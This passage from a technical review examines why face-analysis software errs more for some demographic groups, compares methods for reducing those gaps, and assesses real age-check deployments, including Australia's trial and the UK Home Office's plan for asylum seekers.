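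The difference between men and women is the reverse of the one found in most audits of gender classifiers. *Robustness Disparities in Face Detection* (Dooley, Wei and colleagues, 2022) reports the same reversal in a larger test. The test added three detectors from academic research and measured how far image damage moved the box each detector drew around a face. Damage affected men's pictures more than women's in 19 of 24 combinations of detector and photo collection. The researchers suggest that women's hair may make the head take up more of the picture, but they had no data to test this.

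Lighting affected errors more than skin type did in the 2021 test, with error rates of 12.5% in dim pictures and 7.8% in bright ones. The gap between skin types was narrower in dim light, and in the 2022 test it disappeared in dim light. This suggests that poor exposure of dark skin was not the main cause of the gap, since dim light should then have widened it. Errors rose in dim light for both groups, so the smaller gap did not mean better results for people with darker skin.

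These tests change nothing in a given photograph except the damage, so they show that the damage caused the error. But the groups' original photographs may already have differed, so the tests do not show why the damage affected some groups more. Dooley and colleagues state that they did not examine causes.

They also found that damaging the images raised Amazon's gender error rate from 9.1% to 21.6% and its average age error from 5.9 to 8.3 years. With zoom blur, which smears the picture outwards from the centre, the gender error rate was 61%. This is worse than random guessing, so the figure probably includes faces that the detector missed. A better gender classifier would not help with those faces unless the detector also improved.

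### Changing the mix of training images

If a shortage of training examples causes a group's errors, adding examples of that group should reduce them, and equal shares might give equal errors. Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer (2020) tested this for face recognition in *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* They trained a network 42 times, using two training collections, three training objectives and seven mixes of men and women.

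The table shows part of their results, as reproduced in the 2023 review *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*. The total number of people and images was the same for every mix. Each figure is the percentage of same-person pairs in MORPH that the software failed to match.

| Women's share of training data | Black men | Black women | White men | White women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
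| 0% | 0.2 | 2.1 | 0.5 | 5.1 |
| 25% | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 3.5 |
| 50% | 0.3 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| 75% | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 1.7 | 9.1 | 2.3 |

Leaving a group out of the training data had a strong effect, especially on men. When the data had equal shares of women and men, the software failed on women three to six times as often as on men. According to the review, the gap was smallest when women made up 75% of the data, and among White people this was mainly because men's errors had risen. Albiero and colleagues write instead in their abstract that a mix with more men gives the smallest gap. In both accounts, equal shares did not produce equal accuracy.

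Training on nearly equal numbers of men and women did not make gender classifiers equally accurate across groups either. In *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups*, Krishnan, Almadan and Rattani (2020) trained five networks on FairFace, where 47% of the training images show women. All five were least accurate for Black women, averaging 74.9%, although most had an overall accuracy of about 91%. The number of training images cannot explain this ranking, because the training set contained 6,137 images of Black women and only 2,847 of Middle Eastern women. Yet the networks were more accurate for Middle Eastern women than for any other group of women except Latino women.

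Each group's share of the training data still mattered. The gaps between groups widened when Krishnan and colleagues trained on a deliberately skewed mix. FairFace is also less balanced than its reputation suggests. *Assessing Intersectional Bias in Representations of Pre-Trained Image Recognition Models* (2025) divided its training images into 126 combinations of race, age and gender and found that their sizes differed greatly. The smallest age band had only 842 of the 86,744 images. A network's training data could therefore include many images of Black women but very few of older Black women.

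A more recent experiment by Bahiru and colleagues balanced the data more thoroughly. The accuracy gap between White and Black women was 28 percentage points with training on UTKFace, 14 with FairFace and 6 with the team's own balanced collection.

*Relative Age Estimation Using Face Images* likewise shows that groups with similar numbers of examples can have different errors in age estimation. Jacques Junior and colleagues cite earlier work by Alvi and colleagues in which uneven numbers of men and women in the training data could bias an age model's predictions by gender.

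### When an edit changes more than intended

Experiments with edited or generated faces rely on each edit changing only the intended attribute. Balakrishnan and colleagues found two cases where their edits changed something else. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes also gave him a beard, which makes him easier to recognise as a man. This may be why long hair did not increase errors on men in their test. When they edited a darker-skinned man's face to look like a woman's, the generator tended to add earrings. If the classifiers associated earrings with women, they would have made fewer errors on these faces, which could have hidden a real disadvantage for darker-skinned women.

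People had rated every face for facial hair but not for earrings, so the researchers could correct for the beards but not the earrings. More ratings would solve this problem only for attributes that the researchers think to check.

Newer editing methods have similar faults. *Face Aging via Diffusion-based Editing* (2023) reports that its software for making a face look older or younger also slightly changes the skin tone. The paper attributes this to the underlying image generator, which had learned to associate age with skin tone. In an experiment on age, a classifier's reaction to the new skin tone could therefore be mistaken for a reaction to wrinkles. *MakeupMirror* (2026) presents a method for adding make-up to a photograph that roughly halved the unwanted change in skin tone compared with an earlier method.

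Changing the expression requested from an image generator can also change the apparent age, race and gender of the faces it produces. Wei and colleagues generated 56,000 faces with eight models and varied only the emotion named in the request. Requests for negative emotions such as sadness and fear produced more faces that looked White, middle-aged and male. A researcher who used these pictures to test whether sad expressions raise age estimates would be comparing faces that also differed in apparent age. In six of the eight models, more than 80% of the faces looked between 20 and 39 years old, and young Black women made up about 1.3% of the faces on average. A test set generated this way would have few examples of some of the groups most important to compare.

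Photographing the same person twice, as in the make-up experiment, avoids these problems. But it only works for things that people can put on or take off, or that a photographer can control.

### Four explanations compared

Researchers usually attribute accuracy gaps between groups to too few training examples, poorer photographs, real differences in how faces look or age, or faulty labels. Experiments that change the training data give the best evidence for the first explanation. Face recognition failed on about 5% of image pairs of White women when the training data included no women, and on about 2.5% when women made up half of it. Too few examples can explain only part of the gap, because women still had more errors than men when the training data included equal numbers of both.

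The strongest evidence that poorer photographs are a cause is NIST's comparison of office and border pictures, in which one algorithm's estimates for the same people changed by different amounts in different groups. *Face Recognition Accuracy Across Demographics* (2022) suggests one way this could happen. Faces of African Americans were darker on average in the photographs it studied, and recognition software wrongly matched different people more often when their faces were very dark or very bright. Such faces vary less in brightness in the image, so they carry less information. This fits the small effect of lightening the parliamentary portraits, because brightening a finished picture cannot restore detail that the camera did not record.

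A low score from software that rates photo quality is weaker evidence of a poor photo than a direct measurement of brightness, blur or resolution. *Face Quality Estimation and Its Correlation to Demographic and Non-Demographic Bias* (Terhörst, Kolf and colleagues, 2020) found that four such programs gave lower scores to the groups on which face recognition made more errors. Some of these programs learn what counts as good quality from a recognition model's own results, so a low score may mean only that the model has trouble recognising the face.

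The case for **real differences between faces** as a cause is strongest for age estimation. *Investigating Bias in Deep Face Analysis* (2020) found that age models made larger errors on women than on men, and that the difference grew with age. It suggests that make-up and cosmetic surgery among the celebrities in its data made women's ages harder to see. But the training data may also have included few older women. Balakrishnan and colleagues found that women were younger than men on average in two widely used face collections, so the two explanations are hard to separate.

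Research on recognising facial expressions gives some support. *Faces or Models?* (2026) tested five expression-recognition models, and all were between 11.7 and 15.2 percentage points less accurate on older faces than on young ones. The two models trained on AffectNet, a large collection of expressions, were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy with age. This suggests that the cause is in the faces, such as wrinkles that resemble a frown, though all the models may have been trained on too few older people. Fu and Damer (2022), in *Towards Explaining Demographic Bias through the Eyes of Face Recognition Models*, found that face recognition models responded differently to different ethnic groups in parts of the face where earlier studies had measured structural differences between those groups. This is only a correlation, and they did not test whether the structural differences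 caused errors.

**Faulty labels** can greatly affect age estimates. Jacques Junior and colleagues trained a standard network on the same photographs twice, once with people's real ages as labels and once with their apparent ages, as guessed by onlookers. Its mean absolute error in estimating real age was 10.4 years after training on real ages and 9.2 after training on apparent ages. The researchers suggest that apparent ages are easier to learn from because some people look much older or younger than they are. But if onlookers overestimate women's ages, a model trained on their guesses is likely to do the same, so the labels that give the lower average error could widen the gap between women and men.

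## Trials of methods to reduce the gaps

Developers can try to reduce error gaps between groups by changing the training data, the training objective, how a model adjusts to new photographs, or what happens after it estimates an age. Most trials measure the gap on photographs from the same collection as the training images, so they cannot show whether an improvement lasts when the camera or the population changes. In one trial that used a second collection, a correction that had halved the gap on the first collection made almost no difference on the second.

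### More balanced training data

Bahiru and colleagues built the BalancedFace collection from images in FairFace and UTKFace. They added faces from other collections where an age band or racial group was missing, then sampled the images to even out the shares of 189 combinations of age, race and gender. They trained the same small gender classifier separately on FairFace, UTKFace and BalancedFace.

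| Correct (%) | Trained on UTKFace | Trained on FairFace | Trained on BalancedFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women aged 60 to 69 | 68.0 | 57.9 | 63.2 |
| Men aged 60 to 69 | 93.5 | 88.4 | 85.5 |
| Black women | 55.0 | 65.0 | 72.1 |
| White women | 83.0 | 79.2 | 78.5 |

The BalancedFace model was 5.3 percentage points more accurate than the FairFace model for women in their sixties. The gap between them and men of the same age was 8.2 points smaller, but about a third of that reduction came from lower accuracy for the men. The UTKFace model was still the most accurate of the three for these women. The result is clearer for Black women, because nearly all of the reduction in the gap relative to the FairFace model came from better results for them.

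Overall accuracy was slightly lower with BalancedFace, which Bahiru and colleagues consider an acceptable trade-off. Each model was tested on photographs from its own collection, so the BalancedFace test contained more people from groups that are hard to classify, which may explain part of the drop. A fair comparison would need a fourth collection, since BalancedFace contains images from both of the others.

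Kärkkäinen and Joo's test on photographs from new sources is better evidence that balanced data can help on unfamiliar images, although the labels may have given their FairFace model an advantage.

*Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* (2025) describes a commercial age estimator whose developers balanced their training and test data by age, gender and country of origin. NIST still found the software more accurate for men than for women, and for people aged 20 to 50 than for older people.

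### Training on the worst group

A developer who cannot collect more faces can change what the training procedure minimises. Training gives each image a loss, a number that grows with the error, and normally lowers the average loss over all images. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, studied a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which lowers the average loss of the worst group instead:

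minimise, over all models, the largest value of (average training loss on group g) among the groups g

Suppose group A makes up 90% of the training images and group B 10%. One model has errors of 2.0 years for A and 5.0 for B, and another has errors of 2.6 and 3.5. Ordinary training minimizes the average error, so it favors the first model, which averages 2.3 years instead of 2.7. Group DRO minimizes the worst-group error, so it favors the second, whose worst-group error is 3.5 years instead of 5.0. The average error can't exceed the worst-group error, so group DRO also limits how much the average can rise when the proportions of the groups change (subpopulation shift). This limit is not guaranteed if the photographs within a group change.

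Sagawa and colleagues tested it on CelebA, using the task of telling blond from dark hair. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images showed blond men, so a network could do well by labelling men as dark-haired.

| Correct (%) | Average, ordinary training | Average, group DRO | Worst group, ordinary training | Worst group, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained until it fits every image | 94.8 | 94.7 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
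| Stopped early | 94.6 | 91.8 | 25.0 | 88.3 |
| Strong penalty on large weights | 95.8 | 93.5 | 37.8 | 86.7 |

Group DRO had no effect when training continued until the network had almost memorised the images, because the loss was by then close to zero for every group, leaving no worst group to improve. Stopping early or penalising large weights prevents the network from memorising the rare group, and the choice of objective then matters a great deal. The gain of more than 60 points with early stopping came with a 2.8-point drop in average accuracy.

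Models also tend to do worse on new images of small groups than on those groups' training images. To allow for this, Sagawa and colleagues proposed adding C/√n to a group's loss, where n is the number of its training images and C is a constant the developer chooses. If C is 1, the addition is 0.1 for a group with 100 images and 0.01 for one with 10,000.

Later comparisons found that the benefit depends on the kind of imbalance. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, compared 20 methods on 12 datasets of images, text and medical records, training more than 10,000 models. They sorted the datasets by the main problem in each:

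- **Misleading associations**, such as the one between men and dark hair in CelebA. Many methods improved worst-group accuracy.
- **Rare labels**, where the training data contain few examples of one of the possible answers. Many methods helped here too.
- **Rare groups**, where the training data contain few examples of some kind of person or object. The methods made little difference.
- **Absent groups**, which appear only in the test. The methods brought no overall improvement.

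These results come from the hardest setting, in which the methods were not given each example's group. The best method raised worst-group accuracy from 59.9% to 66.2%, averaged over all 12 datasets. It trains a network in the usual way and then retrains only the last layer on balanced data. For rare groups, balancing the data used to train the last layer made no difference, while balancing the data used to learn the features helped slightly. This is probably because retraining the last layer cannot help much if the network never learned useful features for a group.

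If a face collection includes few older Black women, they are a rare group, so these methods may do little for them. The methods may do more for short-haired women if a gender classifier has learned to associate short hair with men. But none of the 12 datasets involves estimating age or head pose.

A much simpler method is to change how developers choose the final version of a model. They usually save several versions during training and keep the one with the highest overall accuracy. On six of the datasets, the version chosen this way had a worst-group accuracy 15 points below that of the best available version. Yang and colleagues reduced this shortfall to 1.8 points by keeping the version with the highest accuracy on its worst label, which requires no information about groups. However, models with better worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, where precision is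 the share of a model's answers of one kind that are correct. In an age check, this could mean that more of the people accepted as adults are under age.

Methods that help one group can also reduce accuracy for others. *Bridging the gap in FER* (2025) tested remedies for age bias in facial expression recognition, including a loss function that gives more weight to some ages. The remedies substantially reduced the bias against elderly people but sometimes lowered accuracy for children and adults. Only one of the photo collections included elderly people, so the trial could not show whether they would benefit on other photographs.

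### Giving more weight to rare ages

Age estimation needs a different way of counting rare cases, because a network can learn about 71-year-olds from pictures of people aged 70 and 72. In *Delving into Deep Imbalanced Regression*, Yang, Zha and colleagues (2021) found that the number of training images at each exact age was a fairly poor guide to the error at that age, with a correlation of −0.47. When they averaged the counts over neighbouring ages, the correlation strengthened to −0.83. They therefore used the averaged counts to set each image's weight.

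A second adjustment, made during training, moves the average and spread of the network's features at each age towards those of neighbouring ages. In an ordinary network, the features for children under seven looked surprisingly similar to those for 30-year-olds, the most common age in the data.

The methods were tested on AgeDB, using a test set with similar numbers of people at each age. "Common" ages had more than 100 training images each, and "rare" ages had fewer than 20.

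| MAE on AgeDB (years) | All ages | Common | In between | Rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 7.77 | 6.62 | 9.55 | 13.67 |
| Extra weight and both kinds of averaging | 7.55 | 7.01 | 8.24 | 10.79 |

The error for rare ages fell by almost three years, while the error for common ages rose by 0.4 years. On IMDB-WIKI, the same combination reduced the error for rare ages from 26.3 to 22.2 years without increasing the error for common ages. An older method, which creates artificial training examples by blending existing images, left the overall error on both collections about the same or increased it.

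Spreading the training weight evenly from age 0 to 100 could reduce the overestimation of teenagers' ages, according to the theory of pull towards the mean age. In the earlier example with noise of 8 years, the same formula predicts that the average estimate for a 17-year-old would fall from 22.5 to 19.4, and the share of 17-year-olds who pass Challenge-25 would fall from 33% to 22%.

*Injecting Distributional Awareness into MLLMs via Reinforcement Learning for Deep Imbalanced Regression* (2026) reports errors of 7.6 and 6.2 years on the same rare ages for general-purpose models trained with rewards for accurate estimates. It compares these with 12.6 years for the 2021 method, but the best 2021 variant had reached 10.0. The newer models may also have seen some of AgeDB's pictures in earlier training.

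The 2021 gains remained when the mix of ages changed to an even spread in the test images. However, these images came from the same collection as the training images. The trial also compared groups only by age, so it does not show whether women or a particular ethnic group benefited less.

### Carrying fairness to a second collection

Other methods are designed to remove demographic information from the features. In *Jointly De-biasing Face Recognition and Demographic Attribute Estimation*, Gong, Liu and Jain (2019) trained a network to divide its features into four parts, for identity, age, gender and race. Training rewarded the network when, for example, a gender classifier succeeded on the gender part but did no better than chance on the age part. The aim was to estimate age without relying on cues about a person's gender or race.

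Gong and colleagues measured bias as the standard deviation of accuracy across groups, which fell from 10.8 to 7.6 percentage points for age and from 12.4 to 10.2 for gender. The fall could reflect higher accuracy for the worst group or lower accuracy for the best. The test images came from different collections than the training images, but many were also of celebrities. Gong and colleagues had also used several of the test collections to train the models that labelled their training images.

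An, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Transferring Fairness under Distribution Shifts via Fair Consistency Regularization*, tested whether fairness carries over from one dataset to another. They trained gender classifiers on UTKFace and tested them on both UTKFace and FairFace. They measured the gap as the difference between racial groups in the share of women classified correctly, averaged with the same difference for men.

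| Method | Correct on UTKFace (%) | Gap on UTKFace (points) | Correct on FairFace (%) | Gap on FairFace (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 92.9 | 4.8 | 74.5 | 9.9 |
| Fairness correction | 93.2 | 2.4 | 74.4 | 9.8 |
| Correction and self-labelling | 96.6 | 2.2 | 83.9 | 9.3 |
| Correction and balanced self-labelling | 96.1 | 2.6 | 85.5 | 5.7 |

The fairness correction in the second row, like Gong and colleagues' approach, makes race harder to infer from the features. It halved the gap on UTKFace, the source dataset, but left the gap on FairFace unchanged, so a developer who tested only on UTKFace would have concluded that the correction worked.

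The last two methods also learn from FairFace images without gender labels. When the model classifies an unlabelled face with high confidence, its answer is used as the label, and the model is trained to give the same answer when the picture is distorted, for instance by changing its colours. Accuracy on the target rose by more than nine points, but the racial gap barely changed because the model's answers became more stable for some groups than for others.

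An and colleagues' own method gives more weight to groups for which the model gives fewer confident answers. If the model gives confident answers for 900 faces in one group and 100 in another, the second group gets nine times the weight of the first. This reduced the gap on FairFace from 9.3 to 5.7 points and slightly improved accuracy.

This is the strongest evidence here that training can make a gap smaller on another face collection, but the remaining gap is still wider than the uncorrected model's 4.8-point gap on UTKFace. The method also requires race labels for everyone in the target photographs, which few operators record. When the only distortions were cropping and flipping, target accuracy was 77% instead of 86%, so the result depends on choosing distortions that resemble the real difference between the collections. In An and colleagues' tests on computer-generated shapes, the model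 stayed fair when the mix of objects changed, but not when the target contained object sizes it had never seen.

### Adapting the model at the time of use

Test-time adaptation adjusts a trained model using unlabelled photographs from the place where the model is used, without the original training images. Adachi and colleagues developed a method of this kind, called significant-subspace alignment, for estimating age and head pose. They assumed that the network's features should have the same average and spread on the new photographs as on the training images.

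1. **Find the directions in which the features vary.** Before the model leaves the developer, the method runs the source photographs through it and records the average of each feature. It then finds the combinations of features, called directions, along which faces differ most. The 2,048 features of the UTKFace age model varied in only 76 independent directions. The researchers kept up to 100.
2. **Weight each direction by its effect on the output.** If w is the last layer's list of weights and v is a direction, the direction's importance is 1 + |w·v|, so a direction that strongly changes the estimated age counts for more.
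3. **Measure the new photographs.** The method takes 64 target photographs at a time and calculates the mean μ and variance σ² of their features along each direction, with the source mean set to zero.
4. **Compare them with the source.** If λ is the source variance along a direction, the mismatch is ½ × [(μ² + λ)/σ² + (μ² + σ²)/λ − 2]. It is zero when the mean and variance both match. With λ = 4, μ = 1 and σ² = 1, it is 1.75.
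5. **Reduce the mismatch.** Training adjusts only the settings that scale and shift features inside the network, to lower the weighted sum of the mismatches. The last layer stays as it was.

Matching directions rather than individual features matters because many features hardly vary, and dividing by a variance near zero makes the calculation unstable. On Biwi, matching individual features gave a mean R² of 0.672, worse than no adaptation.

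The table gives R² scores for age on damaged UTKFace pictures. "Refreshed averages" is a much simpler method that only recalculates the averages and spreads that the network uses to rescale its features. The last column gives the scores of models fine-tuned with the correct ages.

| R² score | Unadapted | Refreshed averages | Subspace alignment | Fine-tuned with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | −2.54 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
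| Reduced contrast | −3.91 | 0.70 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Fog | −0.03 | 0.39 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Altered brightness | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Mean of all 13 kinds of damage | −0.68 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The rescue is large. If the true ages had a standard deviation of 20 years, the typical (root mean square) error with Gaussian noise would fall from about 38 years to 13. But refreshing the averages alone accounts for about 95% of the mean improvement, so an operator could get most of the benefit without any further training. (Elsewhere the paper gives the unadapted mean as 0.02, but the 13 separate scores average −0.68.)

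In the Biwi head-pose test, networks were trained on one gender and tested on the other. Their mean score rose from 0.706 to 0.778. It rose from 0.73 to 0.78 for networks trained on women and tested on men, and from 0.68 to 0.78 for those trained on men and tested on women. Yaw scores improved little, from 0.48 to 0.51 and from 0.49 to 0.58 respectively. The networks were tested on different people as well as a different gender, so the gain cannot be attributed to closing a gender gap.

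Adachi and colleagues give a single UTKFace score for each kind of image damage, without breaking it down by gender or race, so the improvement could be very uneven across groups. They warn that a model may develop fairness problems if it adapts to biased target data, and advise careful monitoring.

A method that corrects the average estimate could move most of the error to a smaller group. Suppose, as an invented example, that a new camera makes the software underestimate the ages of group A by 2 years but doesn't affect its estimates for group B. If A makes up 90% of the customers, the average estimate is 1.8 years too low. Adding 1.8 years to every estimate corrects the average and leaves A almost correct, but it overestimates B by 1.8 years, so more under-age people in B will pass an age check. The gap between the groups is still 2 years.

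A difference in age between the training faces and a website's visitors could cause similar trouble. If the training faces have an average age of 35 and the visitors 20, the average features of the two groups should differ. Forcing them to match would tend to raise the visitors' estimated ages. The method assumes that the relation between a face and its age is the same in both groups, but matching averages works best when the mix of ages is also the same.

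Nguyen, Huynh and Pham (2026), in *Predictive Spectral Calibration for Source-Free Test-Time Regression*, extended subspace alignment by also limiting how far features spread outside the chosen directions. With their own age model, the extended method had a mean R² of 0.619 on damaged UTKFace pictures, compared with 0.583 for subspace alignment. Subspace alignment had scored 0.731 in its original paper, so the starting model affected the result more than the extension did. Nguyen and colleagues also report no scores by demographic group.

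In *Evaluating Test-Time Adaptation For Facial Expression Recognition Under Natural Cross-Dataset Distribution Shifts*, Turnbull, Grover and colleagues (2026) tested several adaptation methods on the changes between real image collections, which differ from artificial noise and fog. The largest improvement was 11.34%, but no method was best everywhere. Methods that match features helped most when the target images were noisier than the source images, while other methods did better on clean or very different images. An age-check operator would therefore need to know how the images had changed before choosing a method.

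### Changing the decision instead of the model

An operator who buys finished software can't retrain it but can change what they do with each estimate. In the earlier example of an age check, estimates for 17-year-olds averaged 18 in group A and 20 in group B. Suppose estimates for 25-year-olds average 26 in A and 28 in B, with the same spreads as before (3 years in A and 3.5 in B).

| Rule | 17-year-olds accepted, A (%) | 17-year-olds accepted, B (%) | 25-year-olds asked for proof, A (%) | 25-year-olds asked for proof, B (%) |
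|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge-25 for everyone | 1.0 | 7.7 | 37 | 20 |
| Challenge-28 for everyone | 0.04 | 1.1 | 75 | 50 |
| Challenge-25 for A, Challenge-28 for B | 1.0 | 1.1 | 37 | 50 |

**A higher challenge age** protects both groups, but most of the burden falls on young adults. It is the only remedy here that is certain not to let more teenagers through on any photographs, because a stricter rule can't accept a teenager whom the looser rule would have refused. The size of the benefit can still vary with the photographs.

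**Group-specific thresholds** make the false positive rates almost equal without requiring more adults in group A to show proof of age. But 25-year-olds in group B now have to show proof more often than those in group A, because group B's estimates are more spread out and a threshold can correct only the average error.

The operator would also have to ask customers for their sex or ethnicity, or guess it from their faces with software that also makes errors. Thresholds set for one camera may not suit another. With the Incode algorithm in NIST's matched photographs, typical age estimates were higher at the border than in the office for West African women, but lower for East Asian women. Thresholds that gave equal error rates in the office would therefore probably be too low for West African women at the border and unnecessarily strict for East Asian women.

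**Referral to a document check** avoids relying on the software for the least certain cases. Athar and colleagues tested a band around each legal age. With a band of 6 years either side of 60, the software decides only when the estimate is below 54 or at least 66, and an official checks documents for everyone in between. The table shows the errors that remain on each side of each threshold.

| Threshold | Band (years either side) | Younger people placed above it (%) | Older people placed below it (%) |
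|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | none | 5.7 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 60 | none | 2.6 | 21.4 |
| 60 | 6 | 0.2 | 3.6 |

The share of people aged 60 or over whom the software places below 60 drops by 17.8 percentage points. The people no longer placed below 60 now need a document check, as do those in this age group whose estimates fall between 60 and 66, so at least 18% of the group needs one. Across all ages, the bands left between 1% and 9% of records undecided. A noisier camera would leave more errors outside the same band, so its width needs testing again on the new photographs. *Can Text-to-Image Generative Models Accurately Depict Age?* describes a similar precaution, in which the developers attach wide margins to their estimates in live use and do not act on the estimated age alone.

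Referring people to a document check harms those who have no accepted document, because they are turned away. *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (2026), a review of methods for checking age, considers face-based estimation more inclusive than verification, but warns that it may disadvantage some people because of their gender, facial deformities or skin colour. If 5% of 25-year-olds in group A and 15% in group B had no accepted document, about 2% of A's 25-year-olds and 7.5% of B's would be turned away under the separate thresholds in the example, even though the groups' false positive rates are almost the same.

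## Age checks, asylum decisions and exam monitoring in use

Researchers can measure the errors of age software on photos labelled with each person's age, but a website usually cannot do this for its visitors because it does not know how old they are. Most of what is known about errors in real use therefore comes from trials with volunteers, or from disputed cases that a second authority later decided.

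### Australia's trial of age-checking products

Australia has barred under-16s from holding accounts on major social media platforms since December 2025. Before the rule took effect, the government funded a trial of products that could enforce it, run by a British certification company, the Age Check Certification Scheme. The trial's volume on age estimation, *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), covers 13 vendors and about 28,500 tests on face images. The testers combined laboratory tests with school trials, vendor interviews and mystery shopping.

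The best products had a mean absolute error (MAE) of 1.3 to 1.5 years. Across all products, the MAE was 3.2 years for children aged 10 to 12, 2.7 for ages 13 to 15, 2.2 for ages 16 and 17, 2.4 for ages 18 to 20 and 3.7 for ages 21 to 30. The error therefore fell up to age 17 and then rose, although the testers write that accuracy improves with age. With an error of nearly three years just below the legal limit, the software will estimate many 14-year-olds to be 16 and many 17-year-olds to be 15.

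To compare groups, the testers sorted people by Fitzpatrick skin type.

| Skin type | Tests | MAE (years) | MAE divided by the average | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I–II (lightest) | 10,665 | 2.55 | 0.94 | 68.7 |
| III–IV | 10,107 | 2.60 | 0.96 | 63.8 |
| V–VI (darkest) | 2,268 | 3.01 | 1.11 | 68.8 |

(A text version of the same chart gives slightly different sample sizes and accuracy figures.) The MAE was highest for the darkest skin types, but accuracy was lowest for the middle ones.

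The testers judged fairness by adapting the four-fifths rule, which US regulators devised for hiring. Under that rule, an employer's selection rate for each group should be at least 80% of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The testers instead required each group's MAE to be between 0.80 and 1.25 times the average. All three groups passed, and the testers concluded that there was no significant evidence of systemic disparity.

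This test is lenient. With an average of 2.72 years, one group could have an MAE of 2.2 years and another 3.4, and both would pass. The average is the unweighted mean of the three groups' MAEs, so the high error for the darkest skin types raises the average that group is compared with. Weighting by the number of tests gives an average of 2.62 years and a ratio of 1.15 for that group, which would still pass. The calculation also pools the products, so good results for some vendors could offset a bad one for another. The Age Check Certification Scheme suggests that a fuller test would compare false positive rates across skin tones.

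The evidence on Indigenous Australians is weaker still. The testers found no consistent sign of lower accuracy for them, but described the subgroup samples as inadequate. The Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part A*, the main volume, nevertheless lists among its headline findings that the systems performed broadly consistently across demographic groups, "including Indigenous populations". The samples were too small to reveal a gap, so they cannot support that claim.

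Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's data and reached a different conclusion. The newspaper found lower accuracy for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background, so teenagers from these groups were more likely to be placed above the age limit. Both findings could be right, because people of south-east Asian background may share a skin type with people from southern Europe, and a comparison by skin type would then average over the two groups.

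### Wrong results in live age checks

Since July 2025, websites with pornography and some other harmful content have had to check the ages of visitors in the UK. Ofcom, the British regulator, lists facial age estimation among the methods that can be "highly effective" for this. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Ofcom later took a more guarded view. The regulator considers current techniques reasonably good at telling adults from under-18s, but finds that far fewer can tell a 14-year-old from a 16-year-old, the distinction Australia's law depends on.

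Regulators and platforms in the two countries do not seem to have published error rates for live checks by gender or ethnicity. The closest official statement is in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Age Assurance Data Access Study*, where the British government accepts in general terms that age-estimation tools show bias across gender, skin tone and ethnicity. The study attributes this bias to a shortage of representative photographs, especially of children.

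Platforms can count the accounts they close and the appeals they receive, but neither count is an error rate. Closed accounts include both children and wrongly blocked adults, and not every wrongly blocked adult appeals. Suppose a platform wrongly blocks 1,000 adults in group A and 1,500 in group B. If half of those in A appeal but only a fifth of those in B, the platform receives 500 appeals from A and 300 from B, so group B appears to have fewer errors when it has more. Children misclassified as adults have no reason to appeal, so these errors go almost entirely unrecorded.

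Repeated attempts can also distort a platform's records. A teenager who fails twice and passes the third time may appear as two correct refusals and one accepted adult, or only as the accepted adult. A platform could get a better estimate by asking a random sample of checked users for proof of age and breaking the results down by group. Some users would decline or have no documents, and they would probably not be a random subset of the sample.

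### The UK's plan for asylum seekers

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, wants to use the same technology on young people who arrive without documents and claim to be under 18. Immigration officers currently treat these arrivals as children unless two officers independently judge that a person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" an age significantly over 18. If officers doubt the claim less strongly than that, they refer the person to a local authority for a fuller assessment.

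The UK Home Office's guide *Facial age estimation* (29 May 2026) sets out the government's case for the software. Officers already judge age by sight, often under pressure, soon after people have crossed the Channel in small boats. Software would give them a second estimate within seconds, at far lower cost than X-rays or MRI scans, and officers would still make the decision. The Home Office also wants to prevent the opposite mistake, in which an adult is placed in housing or education with children. It accepts that even the best software has an error of around 2.5 years between ages 16 and 18.

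Officers' record of judging age without help supports the argument that they need it. *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026) cites a report by three refugee organisations that found more than 1,300 children whom officers had wrongly assessed as adults between January 2022 and June 2023. The independent inspector of immigration later examined 100 initial decisions. Local authorities had since decided the cases of 29 people whom the Home Office had treated as adults, and found that 22 were children. This shows that errors are common among the cases that somebody checked. It does not show that officers are wrong in three-quarters of all adult decisions, because people with a strong claim to be children are more likely to get a second assessment.

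Critics of the plan disagree about what the government should do. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on it to scrap the plan. According to EIN, a British immigration law service, a coalition of refugee and children's organisations instead warned of new risks unless the government adds robust safeguards. Local Government Lawyer's *Home Office unveils plans to implement facial age estimation technology at border* reports that the British Association of Social Workers expects "major safeguarding mistakes".

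Jha also raises an objection that would hold even if the estimates were more accurate. The estimate is made at the first decision, which determines whether the person enters the child or the adult asylum system. This happens before a social worker is involved, and usually before a lawyer is. The person cannot appeal the decision and can only seek judicial review. Describing the software as only assistive also keeps it outside most of the rules for high-risk AI.

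### Hardship, poor photographs and missing comparisons

The technical objection is that new arrivals differ from the people in the test photographs in several ways at once, which makes this a severe case of domain shift. Lighthouse Reports, a non-profit investigative journalism group, obtained an internal test dated April 2025 in which the Home Office ran seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visas and residence permits. A smaller part showed asylum seekers, and only about 500 people had a photograph taken at first encounter, when officers usually question someone's age.

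Those first photographs were "routinely worse" than pictures of the same people taken months later. The Home Office also suspected that trauma and hard journeys had made people look older, which appeared to affect the estimates. But it could not tell whether health or picture quality was the main cause of the poor results, because both had changed between the two photographs.

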